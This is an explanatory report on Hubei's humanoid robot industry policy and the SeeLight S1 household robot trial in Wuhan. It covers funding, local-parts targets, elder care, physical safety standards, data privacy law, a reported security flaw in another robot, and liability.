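Hubei's government issued its plan for the humanoid robot industry (湖北省人形机器人产业发展突破工程实施方案) in March 2024, according to *人形机器人“荆楚”的工作，妥了* (2025) in Hubei Daily (湖北日报), the province's official newspaper. In June 2026 the Hubei Humanoid Robotics Industry Alliance summarised the policy for 武, the reporter who visited the S1, citing a parent fund of 10 billion yuan, a goal of making 85% of core parts locally, and more than 30 supply-chain companies in Optics Valley.

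Press coverage of the plan gives no end date or output target for humanoids. The nearest published target is in a broader 2024–2026 plan for "future industries", which 湖北日报 described in August 2024. Hubei wanted these industries to reach 100 billion yuan in total by 2026 and about a trillion by 2035. But they also include new materials, energy, space and health, so the broader plan does not show how much the province expected from robots.

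By November 2026 the province's embodied AI industry had passed 40 billion yuan, according to preliminary figures in 湖北日报's *湖北具身智能产业加速奔跑* (2026). The total probably includes sensors, gearboxes and other parts, and perhaps the whole revenue of companies that only partly serve robot makers, because humanoids cannot account for most of it. At 200,000 yuan each, roughly the S1's hardware cost at launch, 40 billion yuan would buy 200,000 robots, but the province's first full assembly line for humanoids made 300 in 2025, according to 极目新闻's *Humanoid robots achieve mass production in Hubei* (2026).

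Sources also differ on whether the 85% figure is a goal or an achievement. In June 2025, a year before the Alliance called it a goal, Optics Valley said it already had 85% "coverage" of 31 key components, according to China Daily's *Wuhan unveils three-year plan for humanoid robot industry* (2025). In November 2026, 湖北日报 again described 85% coverage as already achieved, this time for the whole province.

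Coverage, unlike local content, normally means the share of part types that local companies make, whether or not local robot makers buy them. Suppose a robot needs ten types of part and Hubei companies make nine of them. Coverage is 90%, but if the robot's maker buys only three types locally, its local content by number of types is 30%. Because coverage is easier to achieve, Hubei may have reached 85% coverage while still working towards 85% local content.

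The harder measure matters more to the provincial economy. Wu Junfeng, chairman of the Hubei gearbox maker Kefeng, told 湖北日报 that core parts account for more than 60% of a robot's cost. If 85% of that spending stayed in Hubei, local suppliers would receive about half of each robot's cost. Wuhan's 2025 call for humanoid research projects, *2025年度武汉市人形机器人领域重点研发计划项目申报指南*, encourages local sourcing by requiring, in principle, projects whose main result is a component to supply at least one local robot maker.

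It is unclear how much the S1 contributes to the goal. Its project manager said the team was using more Chinese-made core parts, but these could come from anywhere in the country, and GigaAI has not published a supplier list.

### The funds and subsidies

A parent fund invests mainly in other funds, which then choose companies to invest in. Hubei's parent fund covers AI as well as humanoid robots, and Wuhan planned to put its own 1-billion-yuan fund under it.

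Another fund, the Hubei Humanoid Robot Industry Investment Fund, appeared in the company registry in mid-2025. TechNode's *China's Hubei province establishes $690 million fund to boost humanoid robot industry* (2025) reported that it had a registered capital of 5 billion yuan. The fund's backers include an Optics Valley investment company, city and provincial funds, and two investment firms from the Changjiang group. It may be the first half of the 10 billion or a separate fund beneath it. Registered capital is a commitment, so it does not show how much the backers have paid in or how much has reached robot makers.

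Zhou (2025) reported in *China's Wuhan Sets Up USD139 Million Humanoid Robot Fund* that Wuhan would tolerate losses of up to 100% on a single seed or angel investment, the earliest kinds of start-up funding. Officials who invest public money are normally afraid of losing it, so without such a rule they might back only companies that could easily raise money elsewhere.

The city also subsidises both sides of a trial. An organisation that provides a test site can recover 30% of its investment, and a robot maker can recover 20% of its research and development costs, each up to 1 million yuan. The subsidy could keep a small start-up going for months but would make little difference to GigaAI, which raised 3.5 billion yuan between March and June 2026.

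Public purchasing could matter more than subsidies. Zhou reported that Wuhan's government may pay for a robot's development and then buy the finished product, even before it reaches the market. This makes it more plausible that a public buyer is behind the reported order for 100 S1 robots, though nobody has named one. At the S1's hardware cost, the order would be worth about twenty times the maximum subsidy.

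### What the S1 got from the centre and the Alliance

The province set up the Innovation Centre, which operates as a company chaired by Li Zhengxiang. The coverage does not identify the company's shareholders or give the province's share of its budget.

By November 2026 the centre's incubator housed 26 companies, up from 15 in June. The centre also offers testing and small-scale trial production. In October it published a list of tasks for robot teams from around the world, with prizes of up to 500,000 yuan per task. One task is to make hot dry noodles, Wuhan's best-known breakfast.

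The centre's most valuable product for GigaAI is probably data. 湖北日报 reported that the centre records nearly 25,000 hours of high-quality data from real robots a year, about a twentieth of the national total. GigaAI's GigaBrain-0.7 model was trained on roughly 20,500 hours of real-robot recordings, so the centre could in principle record that much in about ten months.

新华网's *人工智能训练师“解锁”具身智能产业新图景* (2026) reports that the centre had 40 trainers, mostly in their early twenties, who produced more than 20,000 usable records a day. Spread over a year, 25,000 hours is about 68 hours a day, or 1.7 hours per trainer. Each record would then last around 12 seconds, long enough to pick up a packet of crisps and put it in a basket. The centre also has factory, shop, office and laboratory settings, so only part of this data shows housework.

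The Alliance's contribution is much harder to trace. eWeek named it as a development partner, and the Alliance gives reporters information about provincial policy, but none of the coverage says that it paid for anything or lent GigaAI staff or premises. Industry alliances in China usually bring together companies, universities and research institutes, so the Alliance may have helped GigaAI find suppliers or partners.

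| Type of help | On record | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Provincial and city funds, city subsidies | Whether GigaAI received any |
| Premises | The S1's launch at the centre | Terms for using the test flats |
| Training data | A 2025 agreement to build a data factory | How much of the data the S1 learned from |
| Orders | The centre received the first Maker H01, and GigaAI announced an order for 100 S1s | What the centre paid, and who ordered the S1s |

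### National policy and too many robot makers

Hubei's plan followed the 2023 national guidelines for humanoid robots, the *人形机器人创新发展指导意见*. The guidelines said humanoids could be the next product to change whole industries, after computers, smartphones and electric cars. The central government's goals for 2025 were a secure supply of core parts, mass production, two or three companies with global influence and two or three industrial clusters. With so few clusters planned, provinces had a reason to move early, and Hubei published its plan within months.

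Support from Beijing then grew. In March 2025 Premier Li Qiang named embodied AI among the future industries to develop in his government work report. That autumn the Communist Party listed it among six new sources of economic growth in its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, as 盘 (2025) noted in an opinion article urging Hubei to take the opportunity. When Hubei published its own planning text in April 2026, it listed humanoid robots first among its future industries, according to 湖北日报 (2026).

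In June 2026 China's industry ministry and the agency that supervises state-owned companies began a campaign to put humanoid robots to work. South China Morning Post's *China fast tracks humanoid robots and embodied AI industry under nationwide programme* reported that the government wanted more than 100 valuable applications and 10,000 robots in use by the end of the year. Local authorities had to submit plans by the end of June and progress reports by the end of November. The S1's trial was already under way in Optics Valley, so Hubei had a project it could report.

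But private homes were not a priority of the campaign. The application form published by Shanghai's industry authorities lists factories, warehouses, restaurants, shops, medical and elderly care, and emergency rescue, among other settings. Applicants must show that the work is clearly defined, highly standardised and economically feasible. It would be hard to show any of this for work in a family kitchen. It might be easier for a care home, which has long corridors, regular mealtimes and dozens of identical bedrooms.

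The central government has also worried that too many companies are making the same thing. In November 2025 Li Chao, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the country had more than 150 humanoid robot companies, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. Li warned that very similar products could flood the market and squeeze out research. A year later 湖北日报 still counted more than 140 makers nationwide, over ten of them in Hubei. If 140 makers split the campaign's 10,000 robots equally, each would supply about 70.

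Local governments have helped to create this crowd. TechNode named eight other places with humanoid robot funds, including Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chengdu. Hunan, Hubei's southern neighbour, followed in August 2026, when its industry department (2026) set targets of 100 billion yuan in robot revenue by 2028 and 200 billion by 2030, and promised to avoid duplicate projects that ignore local strengths. Hunan sensibly wants to use its experience with construction machinery and trains, but its plan, much like Hubei's, still covers everything from materials and gearboxes to finished robots.

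This duplication is defensible because nobody knows which design will work, and competition between provinces helped China build large solar and electric-car industries. Many of the companies failed, but the survivors became very good at making things cheaply. The danger is that local governments keep weak companies alive because they want their own robot maker. Hubei's tolerance of total losses is useful for a risky first investment but would become expensive if officials also used it to justify a third or fourth.

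A household robot lets Hubei show something different, because most of its other humanoids are meant for industry. One from the company Jingchu is training to carry and sort parts for the car maker Dongfeng, and another, nicknamed Dazhuang ("Big Strong"), inspects electrical substations. The S1 has fewer local rivals, though it has plenty elsewhere in China.

### Would it help an ageing population?

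Huang said in the China Daily article republished by People's Daily Online that rapid ageing and the growing number of two-earner households had created strong demand for companionship and routine housekeeping.

China has a large and growing older population. The National Bureau of Statistics counted about 323 million people aged 60 or over at the end of 2025, or 23% of the population. Hubei had 11.8 million at the 2020 census, about one resident in five, and the share has almost certainly risen since.

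Most older people can look after themselves, but a national survey in 2021 found that about 35 million, 11.6% of the total, had lost some or all of that ability. A commonly quoted estimate puts the number of trained elder-care workers at around half a million, or one for every 70 of these people. Relatives provide much of the remaining care. Official estimates put the domestic-service workforce at more than 30 million. Although that total includes nannies and some carers as well as cleaners, it suggests that trained carers are scarcer than people who can clean a flat.

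Older people usually lose the ability to do household tasks, such as cooking and laundry, before they lose the ability to manage basic bodily care, such as bathing and getting out of bed. A robot that does only housework could therefore help someone stay at home for longer, but it would meet fewer of their needs as they grew frailer.

| Need | What the S1 has shown |
|---|---|
| Preparing food | Heated chicken wings for a reporter, fried eggs in a company video |
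| Washing up and laundry | Loaded a dishwasher and folded clothes in a demonstration |
| Shopping | Nothing |
| Reminders to take medicine | Nothing, though a phone can do this |
| Company | Some interaction, according to GigaAI |
| Washing, dressing or using the toilet | Nothing |
| Getting out of bed or up from a fall | Nothing |

The couple aged 75 who wrote to GigaAI wanted help with cooking and cleaning, medicine reminders, and conversation. The S1 was at least designed for the cooking and cleaning, while a cheap smart speaker can handle the reminders and some of the conversation. But if one of them fell, the robot probably couldn't help them up. Even a light adult weighs far more than a basket of washing, and the robot would also have to support their body safely and react if they panicked or slipped.

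Housework robots could still free up time for human carers. Suppose a carer visits for two hours, spending 80 minutes on housework and 40 on helping an older person wash and dress. If a robot did half of the housework, the carer could leave 40 minutes earlier or spend that time talking with the person. But the carer would still have to travel there and back. The benefit would be larger for an older person who needs no bodily care and could manage without the visit.

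The demographic argument is simpler for working couples, who can wash and dress themselves but mostly lack time. Even a slow robot could save them time if it were reliable.

### What Japan learned from care robots

Japan has subsidised care robots for longer than almost any other country, but robots there haven't always saved as much work as they perform. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright described trials in a nursing home where two machines worked as designed but gave staff more to do. Staff soon stopped using Hug, which helps carers lift residents, because wheeling it from room to room took too long. Pepper, a small humanoid, led exercise classes, but a carer had to stand beside it and encourage residents to join in.

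Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka got a more encouraging result in a larger study of Japanese nursing homes, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021). They used differences in local subsidies to help separate the effect of robots from other differences between the homes. They found that homes with robots employed more care workers, especially on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. The robots seem to have made the work easier without replacing workers.

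The two studies are compatible because Wright watched particular machines in one home, while Eggleston and her co-authors studied many homes with different equipment, including monitoring systems that can save a carer from checking every room at night. Neither study tested a robot that does laundry or clears tables. The S1 might save more labour than a lifting machine because it is supposed to work unattended. But if someone has to help it every half hour, it would have much the same problem as Pepper.

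The Japanese evidence suggests that robots could help Hubei's care homes keep their workers, but it gives little reason to expect robots to make up for a large shortage of carers.

### Jobs and factories come first

Hubei's stated priorities are the best evidence of its motives. On 14 November 2026 the province's Party secretary, Guan Zhi'ou, and its governor, Li Dianxun, met scientists and company heads to discuss embodied AI. *湖北省委、省政府在华中科技大学举办第二场科创沙龙* (吴, 2026) reports that Guan called for basic research, trade in robot data, and more uses in the province's strong industries, which he listed as optoelectronics, cars and health. Health could include elderly care, but the article doesn't report him mentioning housework.

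The Innovation Centre helped to develop a household robot, but its chairman, Li Zhengxiang, told 湖北日报 that Hubei-made robots should go to work in local industry first, starting with smart factories. Wuhan's priorities in 2025 were similar. Zhou reported that the city would concentrate on dangerous work, manufacturing, and public services such as health care and education.

Hubei's policy on robots for older people covers care rather than housework. Its AI plan for 2026 to 2028 calls for work on robotic nursing beds and wider use of rehabilitation and companion robots, according to 湖北日报's *湖北印发深入实施“人工智能+”三年行动方案* (2026). These are closer to the needs of frail people than folding shirts is, and a nursing bed doesn't need to navigate a kitchen.

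In August 2024 Yuan Fang, a Hubei robot engineer at Gelanruo, the company behind Dazhuang, told 湖北日报 that humanoids might help in substations within two years, but that elderly care and housework were five to ten years away, between 2029 and 2034. GigaAI launched the S1 less than two years later, but has yet to show that the robot is ready for a family home.

One reason to support a household robot is the data. Xu Huazhe, a robotics researcher at Tsinghua University who also runs a robot company, told 房 and colleagues that robots can't learn how complicated the real world is from repetitive factory work, but can learn it in homes, which are messy and varied. If he is right, a robot that learns in kitchens could later be more useful in a warehouse, and Hubei could benefit from the S1 even if few families bought one. Xu has a commercial interest in home robots, but his argument is plausible,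 since a model that has handled many kinds of cupboard is less likely to fail at a new one.

Publicity probably matters too, since the public can appreciate a robot that makes breakfast much more easily than a better gearbox. When 湖北日报 described the centre's progress in November, it listed the S1's launch as a national first, alongside the country's first humanoid robot "7S" store and its first sale of real-robot data between companies.

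The choice of housing for skilled workers, rather than for older people, as the test site also fits the industrial motive. There was a good practical reason for it too, since a heavy, unproven machine should not be tested first around someone who could easily fall. GigaAI has promised to give priority to families with elderly members in its later trial, so the demographic argument may still influence how it develops the robot. So far, Hubei has set a target for locally made parts but has not announced one for how many older people a household robot should help.

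## Is it safe at home, and what happens to the data it collects?

GigaAI has described one safety feature of the SeeLight S1, a "compliant control mechanism" that stops the robot around children and pets. It has published no tests of the feature, and none of the coverage mentions a safety certificate for the robot. GigaAI has promised to collect data only with users' informed consent and to use it only for research and product improvement. It has not explained who can see the data, how long the company keeps it, or how it would get consent from visitors.

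### Does it stop before or after it touches someone?

Reports from May 2026 differ on when the robot stops. According to tech360.tv, Zhu Zheng said it freezes as soon as it encounters a child or pet, which suggests it detects them from a distance. Gizmochina (2026) reported that it stops after accidentally touching a person or pet, and humanoid.guide also says it stops on contact.

The contact version is probably right, because compliant control is a way of managing contact. The confusion may come from translation, since the Chinese verb 碰到 can mean either "bump into" or "come across", but the English reports don't include Zhu's original wording.

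An ordinary factory arm tries to reach its target position even if something is in the way, so its motors push harder against an obstacle. With compliant control, the arm behaves as if a spring connected its gripper to the target. In the simplest version, the force is

*F* = *k*(*x*ₜ − *x*)

Here *x*ₜ is the target position, *x* is the gripper's actual position and *k* is the stiffness of the imaginary spring. Suppose a child's arm blocks the gripper three centimetres short of its target. With a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, the robot pushes with 150 newtons, roughly the weight of 15 kilograms, but at 200 newtons per metre it pushes with 6 newtons. The robot can detect the contact by comparing the torque in its joints with the torque the movement should need, and then stop or back away.

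A soft arm is worse at housework, however. At a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, a one-kilogram plate of food would pull the gripper down about five centimetres. The software can correct for this if it has the plate's weight, but it then has to distinguish an unexpectedly heavy plate from a child leaning on the arm. GigaAI has not published the S1's stiffness or the force at which it stops.

Compliance also does little to soften the first instant of a collision, when the arm is already moving. The impact energy is ½*mv*², so doubling the speed quadruples it. A robot that reacts only to contact therefore has to move slowly near people.

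At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August, the roboticist Seth Hutchinson compared several ways to make robots safe around people (杨, 2026, *东北大学教授Seth Hutchinson：走向人机共融的智慧社会*). A robot can track people with cameras, slow down as they approach and stop when they get close. It can also detect an impact and stop quickly. Hutchinson considered both approaches conservative. In a third approach he described, the robot continually replans its movements to avoid the person while it keeps working. He pointed out that the easiest way to make a robot safe is to stop it moving, so the problem is balancing safety with performance.

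The best design for a family would combine cameras that detect people and pets with a body that yields on contact. Cameras can prevent a collision altogether, but they may miss a toddler behind a kitchen island or a cat under the robot's arm.

### Hot pans and blocked doorways

Freezing works well when the robot's own movement is the danger. If a child runs in front of the robot while it is carrying folded shirts, it can stop and wait, and the worst result is a delay. Freezing also helps if the arm is swinging towards someone's face.

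Holding still can make things worse if the robot has already trapped someone. If its gripper has closed on a child's finger, staying in position keeps squeezing the finger, so the robot should open the gripper instead. If its arm has pinned a hand against the counter, the arm needs to give way or back off.

Freezing is less safe when the robot is holding a pan of hot oil, because the pan may stay within a child's reach and, if the hob is still on, the food would keep cooking. Cutting the power could be worse, because the arm might sag or the gripper might open unless brakes or springs hold them. The robot should probably keep the pan level and move it away from the child, but to do that it must be able to locate the child.

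A robot that stops in a doorway can trap people in a room, which is dangerous in a fire or when a parent needs to reach a child. An adult should be able to release the wheels and push the robot aside. GigaAI has not said whether the S1 allows this or whether it has an emergency stop button.

Pets are a separate problem because a cat may rub against the base twenty times a day. If the S1 needed a person to restart it after each contact, it would do very little housework while the family was out. If it restarted by itself after a few seconds, it would need to detect reliably that the cat had left.

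Compliant control also cannot prevent dangerous actions that involve no collision, such as putting a fork in the microwave or leaving bleach beside a child. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes separate semantic, physical and operational layers of safety. Semantic safety means understanding what makes a situation dangerous. In one of the company's examples, a model recognises the risk in a video of a child near an electrical outlet. GigaAI has announced nothing comparable for the S1.

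### Are wheels safer than legs?

The S1 can cut power to its wheels in an emergency without falling over, whereas a walking robot would collapse if it cut power to its legs. A 30-kilogram walking robot with its centre of mass 70 centimetres above the floor releases up to about 200 joules when it collapses. An 80-kilogram wheeled robot moving at 0.3 metres per second has less than 4 joules of kinetic energy, though it could still crush a foot or pin someone against a wall.

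A wheeled robot can still tip over. GigaAI has not published the S1's weight, but if the robot weighs 80 kilograms and its centre of mass is above the middle of a base 50 centimetres wide, a sideways pull of about 163 newtons at a height of 1.2 metres would start to tip it. Making the base 37% narrower, as the plans for the S2 imply, would reduce that force to about 103 newtons at the same weight. Holding a heavy pot in an outstretched arm would reduce it further.

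### What the safety standards require

China has had a national standard for household service robots, GB/T 41527-2022, since July 2022. It is a recommended standard, so GigaAI does not automatically have to follow it. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the standard is used together with GB 4706.1, the general safety standard for household appliances.

The S1 almost certainly belongs in the standard's type 3, which includes mobile household robots heavier than 20 kilograms. These may travel at up to 6 kilometres an hour in open space and 4 in confined space. Their stopping distance in metres must be less than 1.2 times their top automatic speed in metres per second. A robot with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second would have to stop within 36 centimetres, and one with a top speed of 6 kilometres an hour within two metres.

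The rules for restarting matter in a home with pets. If a stationary obstacle enters the area where the robot still has room to stop, the robot must stop or drive around it, and may continue by itself once the way is clear. If an obstacle enters the zone where contact is likely while the robot is moving, the robot must stop and cut power to the motors, either immediately or after braking, and may not move again until a person intervenes. A dog asleep in the hall would therefore cause a short delay, while a cat that darted under the base could stop the robot for the rest of the day if nobody was there to intervene.

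Testers use two cylinders as obstacles, one lying down and one standing 40 centimetres high and 7 centimetres thick. Both are covered in dark cloth that reflects only 5% to 10% of light, which makes them hard for optical sensors to detect. But the tests are done in light of 100 to 1,000 lux, so they provide little evidence of how well a robot would detect a black cat in an unlit hallway.

Where moving parts could pinch someone, the standard also limits the force on a test probe to 15 newtons, unless a guard keeps the probe out. A robot with grippers could have difficulty meeting this limit. To hold a three-kilogram pot by friction alone, a two-jaw gripper has to press with about 29 newtons on each side if the coefficient of friction is 0.5. The S1 would need to keep people's fingers out of the jaws or squeeze hard only after confirming that it was holding an object.

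Other requirements deal with ordinary household accidents. Testers pour half a litre of salt water over any surface where someone might put a cup, and place 75 kilograms on any surface where someone might sit. The robot must detect a drop of about 11 centimetres, such as at the top of a staircase. Its safety must not depend entirely on a remote connection, and users must not be able to switch off critical safety functions. The standard leaves hazards from a robot's particular job, such as cooking, to other standards, so a robot could pass all of these tests without anyone checking how it handles hot oil.

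The main international safety standard is ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots. According to BSI, the British standards body, it allows close contact between people and robots and includes mobile servant robots, the category closest to the S1. Under the standard, manufacturers are expected to assess and reduce the risks of their own robots. The second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft in mid-2026.

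A 2024 draft of the new edition would add clauses on cybersecurity and data protection. It also covers power failure, extreme temperatures, collisions, instability while carrying loads, and moving a robot in an emergency. These hazards are much closer to those of a household robot holding a hot pan in a doorway. But the draft excludes robots made before the new edition is published, so it would not cover the S1s that GigaAI has already put in Wuhan.

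China is also preparing standards specifically for humanoids. In February 2026, a national standards committee released a six-part framework that includes a part on safety and ethics (Xinhua, 2026). A framework mainly sets out which standards to write. In August, the industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028, including standards for safety governance, ethics and unique robot identifiers, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The public comment period closed on 23 September.

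A narrower, voluntary document, T/CI 1070-2025, covers the safe design of service robots that help with daily living. An association published it in June 2025. In June 2026, Beijing launched a service that can give each humanoid a traceable identity from manufacture to recycling, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). The service could help investigators find other robots with the same faulty part, but it does not test whether a robot is safe.

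GigaAI may have had the S1 tested privately, and a prototype does not need every certificate a retail product would. Still, the company plans to give priority to families with elderly people, children or pets. UBTECH is more cautious with one of its research and education humanoids. Its *Precautions* allow only adults to use the robot, and people with limited sensory or cognitive abilities need trained help. A research robot is a different product, but a frail 75-year-old faces much the same danger from either robot's heavy moving arm.

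### What a household robot records

A robot has to see dishes to clear them away, so it will record far more than a smart speaker does. GigaAI has not listed what the S1 records, but the table shows what a robot doing the same jobs is likely to collect.

| Recording | Why the robot needs it | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Images and distances | To find and grasp objects | Faces, medicines, letters, people undressed |
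| Speech | To understand requests | Voices and nearby conversations |
| Map of the home | To move between rooms | The layout, the number of beds, where things are kept |
| Record of chores | To find faults | When people wake, eat and go out |
| Joint positions and forces | To train the model | Little about the family on their own |

These records reveal more when combined. A burglar could use a request for breakfast for two at seven, a gap in requests until six in the evening and a map showing the front door to plan when to break in.

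Ye Yun told Chen and Liu that GigaAI would use all the data it collected only for product research and optimisation. Read strictly, this promise rules out using the data for advertising or selling recordings to other companies.

"Product research" is broad, though. GigaAI's robot models also run on its Maker factory robots, so video of a family's kitchen might help train a product for a car-parts plant. In its August text, published by 中华网, the company adds that experience from furniture malls will help its world model understand homes. It also says it strictly follows data-security and personal-information law, but gives no details.

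Liu Shaoshan, the robotics researcher in Shenzhen, suggested three rules to Gong. Companies should process images and make decisions inside the home as far as possible, collect only the data each task requires, and protect it with separate hardware, encryption, access controls and audits. The first rule is easier to follow with a finished product than during a trial. Even if the S1 processes all its data on board, GigaAI needs recordings of the robot's mistakes to correct them, and some of those recordings may come from bedrooms.

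### Does the family's consent cover everyone?

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies to recordings that can identify someone. A company that relies on consent has to explain clearly what it collects, why, and how long it will keep the data. It has to get fresh consent if its purpose changes, and it may keep the data only as long as necessary. People can withdraw their consent, and the company then has to delete their data unless it has another legal ground to keep it. However, deleting a video does not remove what an AI model has already learned from it.

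Sensitive information includes health data, biometric data used to identify people, and all personal information about children under 14. A company can handle it only for a specific purpose, when it is really necessary, and with separate consent. For a child under 14, a parent or guardian has to consent. A single checkbox covering everything the robot records would therefore probably not be enough.

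Recordings of visitors are the hardest case. The law's exemption for people who handle personal information for their own household affairs probably covers a family that uses the robot at home, but it does not cover a company that copies the recordings to its own servers. A mother can consent for herself and her young son, but not for his friend who comes to play. GigaAI would need consent from the friend's parents, or another legal basis for keeping the recording.

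The family could pause recording when guests arrive, or the robot could blur faces and delete speech before any data leave the home. A light could show when it is recording. Blurring faces would not always make people anonymous, because a voice or a family photograph on the wall may still identify them. GigaAI has not announced any of these measures.

A November commentary in the overseas edition of People's Daily argued that companion robots should require informed consent from relatives or guardians, and should have a one-button shutdown and a way for a person to take control. It also argued that companies should set limits on data collection while designing the product, rather than after something goes wrong. Letting a person take control remotely also raises a privacy problem, because the operator would have to see into the home.

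### Could someone hack it?

Security researchers have already found serious weaknesses in Unitree's G1, a humanoid robot on sale. *Cybersecurity AI: Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* (2025), by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, reports that someone nearby could take full control of the G1 through a flaw in its wireless set-up. The robot also sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. Unitree later said that it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates.

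Mayoral-Vilches works for a company that sells robot security, so he has an interest in finding such flaws. But he and his co-authors also called the G1's overall security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that other robots may be less secure.

None of this shows that the S1 has the same flaws, but it does show that privacy depends on keeping intruders out as well as on a company's promises about how it will use data. Security also affects physical safety. Compliant control depends on software, so an attacker who could raise the stiffness or the force limit might make the arm dangerous. A separate safety circuit that the main computer cannot override would reduce that risk.

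### Who would pay if something went wrong?

GigaAI would probably be liable for most harm that a faulty S1 caused during a free trial, but it has not published trial terms or announced any insurance. Since July 2024, the rules implementing China's consumer protection law have explicitly required businesses to make sure that products they provide for free trial use meet the requirements for personal and property safety.

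Under China's Civil Code, a manufacturer is also liable for harm from a defective product, and the injured person does not have to prove negligence. This would help a guest who never signed anything. But the Product Quality Law gives a manufacturer a defence if it had not yet put the product into circulation. GigaAI could argue that a trial robot is still its own test equipment, though a family could answer that the company had handed the robot over for everyday use. If GigaAI won that argument, the injured person could still claim for negligence.

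The family might share responsibility. If parents ignored clear instructions and left a toddler alone with a robot carrying hot oil, a court could reduce GigaAI's share. But a waiver in the trial agreement would not protect GigaAI from liability for injuries, because the Civil Code makes such clauses invalid. A waiver for property damage, such as a broken vase, would be more likely to be valid, unless GigaAI caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence.

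The family could struggle to prove what happened, because the best evidence would be the robot's own recordings, which GigaAI would probably hold. The trial agreement should therefore give families access to the recordings after an accident. The People's Daily commentary also called for clearer rules on harder cases, such as a robot that fails to call for help when an old person falls. Whether GigaAI was responsible in such a case would depend largely on what it had promised the S1 would do. A family wouldn't expect a robot sold only to fold laundry to notice a fall, but they might expect it of the S1, which its project manager described as a "family companion".
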